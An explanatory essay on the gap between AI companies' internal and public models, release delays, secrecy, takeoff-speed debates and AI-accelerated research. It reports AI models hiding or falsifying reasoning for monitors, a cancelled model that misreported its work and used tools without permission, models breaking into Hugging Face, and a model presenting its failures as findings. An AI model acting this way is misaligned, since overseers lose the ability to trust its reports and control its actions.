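Outsiders might compare a company's chips with the number it needs to serve its customers. If a company has a million chips and its public models seem to need 600,000, the other 400,000 are unaccounted for. But if those models need only half as many chips as outsiders think, that number rises to 700,000. The unaccounted-for chips could be running a secret intelligence explosion or ordinary experiments, or they could be idle.

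AI companies hold the information that would settle whether a large project could keep a major advance secret. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work and publish how much goes to improving capabilities, but they warn that companies could cheat a basic version of the scheme. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see inside AI companies, and gives a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its computing power. Voluntary figures like these are less useful when a company wants to hide an advance.

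### Existence, capability and method

A developer can hide that a strong model exists, what it can do, or how it was made. The Manhattan Project hid the same three things about the atomic bomb from the public until August 1945, when Truman announced the bomb's existence and power. Six days later the government published the Smyth Report, which contained general technical information but no atomic secrets. Soviet spies had already obtained much of the method.

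A model's existence is the hardest fact to hide, because everyone who uses the model knows about it and can reveal it in a sentence. It is also often the least valuable secret, since outsiders already assume that a leading company has something better than its public products.

A method is the easiest to keep from the public. A leaker needs code or detailed documents, which most readers couldn't use. Companies can also sell a model without explaining how they built it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Rival companies and foreign governments are much more capable of using a stolen method, so this secret needs the strongest protection against spies. Publishing a model's level of performance gives away less. When Pachocki released OpenAI's perplexity figures, he wrote that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure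 of Intelligence*), but the figures didn't show them how to catch up.

How hard a capability is to hide depends on what the company does with it. A model that proves theorems or makes money in financial markets produces results that outsiders can see, even if they can't tell the source. The ability to do AI research would be easier to conceal than most, because its main products are experiments, code and better models, which can all stay inside the company. A company can also avoid creating evidence of a capability by not running the relevant tests, although it then knows less about its own model.

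## How far ahead of public models are the companies' internal ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to show how long two of their models existed internally before public release. The gaps were about three and a half months and seven months. For a few other models, the dates give only a minimum.

The gap changes as each company finishes and releases models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described the underlying model as the most capable it had trained, so for most tasks the public briefly had the company's best model. Two months later, Anthropic reported a mathematical result from a research version of Claude that outsiders could not use.

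OpenAI was already working on a successor when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had restarted a large training run six days earlier, having held back such runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed", which doesn't rule out stronger internal models.

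### Dates from company documents

The most precise dates are for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, but gave access only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair rates modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of autonomy and hacking.

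| Model | Earliest known internal date | Announcement | General release | Known interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| **OpenAI's olympiad model** | Only the announcement is known | 19 July 2025 | No date given at the announcement | Unknown |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 7 April 2026 | Withheld; the similar Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 | 42 days to announcement, 105 to Fable 5 |
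| **GPT-6 Astra** | Only the announcement is known | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |
| **Research version of Claude** | Only the announcement is known | 10 August 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 106 days, if it is a single model |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | Only the announcement is known | 28 September 2026 | Cancelled | None |

An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The company said at the time that it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

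The earliest date for GPT-4 is the end of training, while for Mythos Preview it is 24 February, when staff gained wide access. Mythos Preview existed for some time before then. Anthropic had noticed during training that it would probably be very capable, and spent 24 hours testing its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The figure for Astra is also a minimum, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before more of the staff could use Astra models as coding agents, but gives no dates for it.

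Release dates are also less definite than they look. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for about five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, so some people used it without knowing. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access can also be interrupted after a release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes a notice that the company had restored access to Fable 5.

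A model can be public for some purposes but not others. When software filters detect that a Fable 5 user is asking about hacking, Anthropic's apps pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking. The 105 days are therefore a fair measure of how long the public waited for Mythos-level programming or office work, but not for Mythos-level hacking, which Fable 5 did not provide.

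### A guess of three to nine months

In his April 2025 essay for AI Futures, Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before its developer announces it. He had kept the essay in draft for a year, so the guess may predate April 2025.

GPT-4's seven-month gap fits the guess. Mythos Preview's 42 days are less than half of the lower limit, but they are counted from the start of internal use. The guess would still be right if the model had the capability by about 7 January 2026, seven weeks before most staff could use it. That is plausible, given what Anthropic noticed during training, but the company has not said when the model first reached that level. The other four rows of the table can't be used to test the guess, because the earliest known date for each model is its announcement.

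OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day, so the public waited equally long for news of the model and for access to it. In 2026 both companies announced results from models well before releasing them, so the wait for news became shorter than the wait for access. Kokotajlo's range fits the 105 days the public waited for a model like Mythos Preview better than it fits the 42 days before the announcement. Two cases are too few to show whether the range was typical.

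The known cases probably understate the gap, because the models a company holds back longest are the last to appear in any list of release dates. Suppose a company has built four models. It released two of them after two months each and has held the other two for ten months so far. The average delay is two months for the released models but already six months for all four, and the second figure will keep rising until the company releases or abandons the other two. Outsiders also can't count a model they have never heard of.

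### How a constant delay can hide a growing gap

Patel points out that the same delay represents a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *T* months, and that a company releases each model *d* months after building it. Its best internal model is then ahead of its best public one by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*).

If public models lag internal ones by six months, the internal models are about 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every two months. Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months for the lag gives factors of 1.7 to 4.8 at the slower rate and 2.8 to 23 at the faster one.

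The factor's meaning depends on the measure. For the length of tasks a model can complete, a factor of 8 could mean that the public model handles two-hour jobs while the internal one handles sixteen-hour jobs, but it does not mean that the internal model is eight times as intelligent.

Outsiders would not see the gap growing at the time. Suppose that progress inside the company jumps from the slower rate to the faster one, while the delay stays at six months. For the next six months, the company releases models it built before the jump, so public models keep improving at the old rate. Meanwhile, the gap grows from a factor of 2.8 to 4 after two months, 5.7 after four and 8 after six. To keep the factor at 2.8 in the long run, the company would have to shorten its delay to three months.

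Both doubling rates are illustrative, though the slower one has some basis. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024.

The companies' newer internal measurements use scales that can't be converted into a doubling time. Anthropic scores its models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, and in June 2026 Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount. Anthropic took the similar margins as evidence against the compounding acceleration that automated research might produce. But later in the year, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed a recent acceleration in OpenAI's perplexity record. If progress did accelerate in late 2026, a delay as long as those of early 2026 would now mean a larger difference in capability.

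Competition partly offsets this, because the public can choose among several companies' models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In an invented example, company A releases its models after four months, while company B is two months behind A in its research but releases after only one month. The best public model is then B's, which is three months behind A's best internal model, while A's own public model is four months behind. If B also waited four months, A's public model would be the best available and the gap would rise to four months.

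### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The report cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, including people inside and outside the two companies. The public models were presumably Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the companies were selling by then.

The sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. They mentioned rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said that the new models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. But the report also said that no internal model yet far surpassed people in virtually every field.

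Both companies responded by talking about safety, and Anthropic's spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training. In the published replies, neither company confirmed or denied that its internal models were far more powerful than its public ones.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that somebody invented the gap, but it is weak evidence of the gap's size. Colleagues at the same company may all have seen the same few demonstrations, and people who want to stop companies training new models have a reason to emphasise how strong the latest ones are. The report gave no test scores, dates or names for the models. "Far more powerful" might describe a model that can do original mathematics but is only slightly better than Fable 5.2 at ordinary office work.

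The two charts from Pachocki and Kaplan are the closest thing to a published measurement. They leave out reinforcement learning, which Mills names as one of the main causes of the recent progress, so outsiders can't use them to check how much better the unreleased models are at the tasks that alarmed the employees.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Outsiders have better evidence about mathematics, because they can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. The most famous problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. These zeros are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers.

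In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed but made progress on a related problem, proving what share of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the work, and two outside experts examined the paper. Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

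About a hundred days later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Alpöge released it as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Even this result reached the public late. Deccan Chronicle reported in *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) that Alpöge admitted the timing was "horrible" but felt unable to hold the news back any longer, so he had evidently kept it to himself for some time.

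An expert, an unreleased model and a large amount of computing produced the proof together, and we can't tell from the proof how much each contributed. To measure the model's advantage, someone would have to give a public model the same expert, instructions and computing budget, and see how far it got.

The amount spent on running a model may matter a great deal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. Parekh estimates that a subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in that time. Part of the apparent gap between the company and its customers is therefore a difference in spending. A customer could buy 31 million tokens from the best public models for about $1,250, but would still not have access to the unreleased model.

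OpenAI has published similar results. In May 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 1 August it published ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits them to an internal version of Astra. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which answered a central question in group theory. Another gave new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI released Lean proofs for all ten.

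The tokens used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model at the time. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If OpenAI attempted 20 problems at that cost, it spent $40,000 and Astra solved half of them. If it attempted 1,000, it spent $2 million and Astra solved 1%. The ten proofs are correct in either case, but they would be evidence of very different abilities.

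Announcing such results tells competitors, governments and the public roughly what the company can do. OpenAI also spent a week briefing officials in Washington about Astra before its release, according to Axios. But outsiders could see only the problems OpenAI had chosen to publish. They couldn't give Astra a new problem, count its failures or find out what else it was good at. This lasted 33 days, until organisations with early access could start testing it. The research version of Claude was still unavailable 106 days after its first announced result.

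### Why a finished model stays inside

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in safety tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

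Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in both respects. OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company decided to work on the safety of later and more capable models instead of repairing this one. By late November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation delayed the public's access to a new model by less than two months.

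Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos Preview because it feared that people would use the model to attack computer systems. It considered Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had trained, by almost every available measure, and its safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic released Fable 5, with new safeguards, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Better filters can reduce the risk of people misusing a well-behaved model, but they would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty.

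OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was therefore slowing its own research as well as Astra's release.

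Delaying a model's training, unlike delaying its release, need not widen the gap between internal and public models. Lotz reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. If Anthropic then finishes the model six weeks late and releases it after the usual testing, the public waits longer but the gap is no larger. It may even be smaller for a while, because Anthropic's staff also go without the new model.

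Unfinished product work can delay a model that is already safe enough to sell. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that blocked too much because perfecting them would have delayed the launch. It later changed the biology filters to interrupt far fewer legitimate requests. If the company had finished that work first, its staff would have had a Mythos-level model to themselves for longer. Anthropic has not said how much of the 105 days went to safeguards rather than ordinary preparations such as interfaces and contracts.

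Cost may be another reason to keep a model private. Parekh lists Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An expensive model attracts fewer customers, and serving them uses chips that the company could use for research. A research model that needs many hours of computing for each answer might be useful to a staff mathematician but impractical as a product. However, neither company gave cost as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra, so the evidence that cost has kept a model private is weak.

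Deliberate secrecy is the hardest reason to detect, because a company hiding a model won't say so. The two models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to MacRumors (2026), a "more capable pre-release model" that was not Astra. OpenAI therefore had at least two unreleased models that summer, and the public heard about one of them because of the break-in. Companies rarely announce every model they are testing, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to conceal it, but a model kept secret on purpose would have looked the same to outsiders until something went wrong.

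## Does AI capability advance in jumps?

A long delay before release can make steady progress look abrupt to the public. Progress inside a developer may also be abrupt. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks debating whether one AI project might improve its own system so quickly that it overtook everyone else, which they called going "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

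### One project or many small insights?

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving other tools, and uses each improvement to make the next. It keeps the best results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

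The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

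Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. The tools helped people write and share documents, but the same human brains still did the thinking. An AI that improves AI would be improving the thing that does the thinking, so each gain would help produce the next. Yudkowsky called this "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. For most of the construction, any chain reaction died out. A little more material then made each generation of neutrons slightly larger than the last, and the reaction grew by itself. Fermi had worked out roughly when this would happen, so the abrupt change didn't surprise him.

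Hanson's best reply was that he couldn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any faster than a team of people with good tools. He said the best competitor's lead grows if winning one round helps it win the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead shrinks if competitors learn about each other's work, share standards or need each other's products. The first adopters of farming and industry became less dominant than those of earlier transitions, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to contain.

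Much of the evidence since then fits Hanson's view. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year for a decade. It attributes this mostly to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The leading American companies have also stayed within a few months of each other.

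But people did nearly all of that decade's research, so it is weak evidence about what happens when AI does much of the work. The leading companies now resemble UberTool in that they use their own models to build better ones and keep many of their methods private. This secrecy should widen the leader's advantage, according to Hanson's own list.

### A weaker version usually comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more general argument against jumps. When a machine would be very valuable, many people try to build it. A slightly worse version is usually easier to build, so someone builds and uses that first. Before there is an AI that is excellent at improving AI, there should therefore be one that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre one will already have sped up research.

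Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He did not expect such a takeoff to feel slow. For comparison, output growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double.

Supporters of a fast takeoff often cite human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated a few million years ago, but only humans build cities. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. A neglected ability can improve very quickly once selection favors it. AI developers are already trying to make their systems as useful as they can, so there are fewer easy gains left that could produce a sudden improvement.

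The argument assumes that the weaker version is useful. A bridge that reaches only nine tenths of the way across a river is useless, and Goertzel and Wigmore thought a nearly complete AGI might be similar. Language models have not followed that pattern, since companies have sold one imperfect version after another. However, a developer can also keep a weaker version private and use it to speed up its own research.

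In 2022 Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at more than 16%, while Christiano put it below 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's wider view.

### How smooth growth can look sudden

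A simple equation separates much of the disagreement about facts from the disagreement about words. Let *A* be AI capability on some measure, and suppose that capability affects the speed of further research:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*

The left side is the rate at which capability grows. The constant *c* sets the general speed, and *p* describes how strongly capability feeds back into research.

If *p* is below 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Of the two engineers Hanson imagined in 1998, the one whose task never gets harder has a *p* of 2, and the one whose steps each get 1% harder has a *p* of 1.

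When *A* starts at 1 and *p* is not 1, the solution is

*A* = (1 − (*p* − 1)*ct*)^(−1/(*p* − 1)).

The table uses a *c* of 1 per year.

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1 year** | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| **1.5 years** | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| **1.8 years** | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |

With *p* at 1.5, capability takes a year to rise from 1 to 4, then less than ten months to reach 100. The growth is continuous, but if a company releases a model every six months, the public sees levels of 1, 1.8, 4 and 16, and the last release looks like a breakthrough. A forecaster who expected capability to keep quadrupling every year, as it did in the first, would predict a level of about 12 after 1.8 years, when the actual level would be 100.

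The value of *p* is hard to determine because the curves start out so close together. After three months, capability is 1.31 with *p* at 1.5 and 1.28 with *p* at 1, a 2% difference that most AI tests aren't precise enough to detect. After six months the difference is 8%. It is unmistakable at 18 months, but by then the hyperbolic curve is only six months from infinity.

No real quantity reaches infinity, so hyperbolic growth must eventually slow. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect shortages and other frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches that limit. Nobody knows when this would happen with automated AI research. The world may have time to adapt if growth slows at ten times today's capability, but a slowdown at a million times would probably come too late to help much.

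Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on how ability is measured. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each new ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, this growth produces steady, linear progress. If abilities rise in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially.

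### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps in the record values of nearly forty historical trends, and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten jumps that clearly equaled more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

Some of the ten jumps happened because somebody decided to build something much bigger. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times the size of any earlier ship, and the George Washington Bridge of 1931 nearly doubled the longest span. Others depended on a new principle. In 1987, physicists announced a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a far higher temperature than any known before. The list also includes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

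The same invention can be a jump on one measure and not on another. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram by the equivalent of several thousand years of earlier progress at once, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. Its evidence on cost was weak, however. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time needed to send a short message from days to hours or less, but it failed after about three weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866.

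These figures probably overstate how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after someone had suggested that they contained a discontinuity. The threshold of a century of progress also suits slow fields better than fast ones, since two years of progress in language models arriving all at once would matter more than a century of progress in bridges.

A jump caused by greater spending is less likely to surprise its developers than one caused by a new principle. A company that spends ten times as much as usual on one training run might produce a jump like that of the *Great Eastern*, but its managers would have approved the budget months earlier. A new principle could surprise the people who find it, as Vinge expected of the last step to superhuman AI.

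### Emergent abilities

Researchers have also argued about whether jumps occur within the steady growth of language models. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while a version with 13 billion parameters often could. The paper listed dozens of such abilities and said bigger models might have others that nobody expected.

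Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of the jumps. A test that marks a sum as right or wrong gives no credit for getting four out of five digits right. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also made an ordinary image-recognition model seem to gain an ability suddenly by scoring it more strictly.

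A long task has the same effect as a strict scoring rule. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 99% it does so 61% of the time. A rise of nine percentage points in reliability on each step therefore takes the model's score from almost nothing to more than half.

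Wei's side could reasonably answer that people often care about the strict score. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one missing line may not run. So the ability to finish a task can appear abruptly even when the skill behind it has improved smoothly. Someone who tracks only finished tasks may miss the warning that tracking the skill should give.

In 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, refined both positions. The researchers gave models very long but simple tasks and supplied the plan and the facts, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Small gains in accuracy per step produced very large gains in the length of task a model could finish. However, the steps were not independent, because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this problem,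 so a new training method could produce a bigger improvement than the 50-step calculation suggests.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that random variation between training runs can also make smooth progress look like a jump. They trained small models many times with different random starting points, and on some tasks each model either learned the skill or didn't. The share that learned it rose smoothly with model size, but someone who trained each size only once could have seen failure at one size and success at the next. Because of the cost, frontier developers rarely repeat their largest training runs, so chance may cause some of the surprises they report.

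### Thirty-two problems in six months

The most striking apparent jump of 2026 is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Lucky searches for a counterexample don't explain most of the AI results. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

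A count like this can jump while ability rises steadily, because many problems may be about equally hard. In an invented example, 100 problems have difficulties that cluster around 100 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and a model solves every problem below its own level. The model improves by 5 points every six months. It solves 2 problems at level 90, 16 at 95, 50 at 100 and 84 at 105, so the count rises by 14 in the first six months and by 34 in each of the next two six-month periods.

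The count also depends on how many problems people give the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a release in October for which OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 major open problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, and 63% of those were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. At that rate, a mathematician who gave the model 50 problems would get about three full solutions, whereas OpenAI got more than 230. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so OpenAI could afford to try thousands of problems.

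Changes in record-keeping can add to counts of solved problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on one website between January 2024 and August 2025, partly because someone rediscovered solutions that were years old.

The mathematical progress is still real. In July 2025 the best systems matched the strongest school students, and sixteen months later an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Weaker results came in between, as Christiano's argument predicts, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in May 2026 and the ten results that OpenAI published in August. But they came only months apart, so an observer who checked once a year would have missed nearly all of them.

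### What people can hand over

A system can score higher without becoming more useful. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. One was a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the theoretical speedup is so slight that Aaronson didn't expect anyone to use the method soon. He did expect practical value eventually, once people understood the new ideas.

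Epoch AI, a research group, measured usefulness by giving models tasks from its own work and grading their work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. All of their work would still have had to be revised or rejected. In one experiment, Astra set such a low limit on text length that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

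A month later Epoch tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with four other models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the staff standard on any task. Fable and Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Fable averaged 82% for the quality of its actual work and Astra 65%.

No model succeeded on any task, but this is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. If an evaluator removes each task that a model masters, models will fail every task that remains, however many they have mastered.

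Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over a task once a model meets the full standard, which suggests that usefulness may jump as models get close to that standard. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking a model's attempt takes three. If the model does 65% of the work well, the employee also spends 3.5 hours redoing the rest, for a total of 6.5. At 90%, the total is 4. Once the model is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, the total is zero. The last 10 points therefore save 4 hours, compared with 2.5 for the 25 points before them.

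A jump of this kind is easier to anticipate than a scientific breakthrough, because anyone who grades the partial work can see the model approaching the standard. It would still look abrupt in employment figures or company accounts. It could also happen first inside an AI company, for instance when researchers stop checking the code their models write.

### Is research itself speeding up?

Solved problems and finished tasks do not directly measure the underlying capability or how fast developers are improving it. The heads of the companies have made strong statements about that speed. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was beginning across the industry, and he asked for limits on the pace.

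OpenAI described a similar change. According to The Decoder, the company said that its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, from fixing training systems to running experiments, and that each researcher's output of AI-generated tokens had more than doubled. Sol had also carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. More tokens don't necessarily mean more progress, though, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

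METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, because outsiders carried it out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, which took eleven weeks and drew on internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. That roughly fits Amodei's account, in which AI became the main cause only during 2026.

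The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The new pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the analysts treated the benchmarks. It was only 1.4 times the old pace when they included models from other companies, so part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up with competitors.

Even a doubling of the pace of overall progress would mean that AI makes researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Overall progress depends on both better algorithms and more computing power. If growth in computing power doesn't speed up, algorithms must supply all of the extra speed, and Cotra estimated that they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before.

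Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power can't grow, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so working two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore estimated that about ten times as much labour would be needed, with a wide margin of error.

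Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to that figure. But in a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that people's reports of their own speed can be badly wrong.

A test by Epoch in October points the other way (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training. It compared the results with a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignored how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved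 2%, which Epoch did not count as an improvement.

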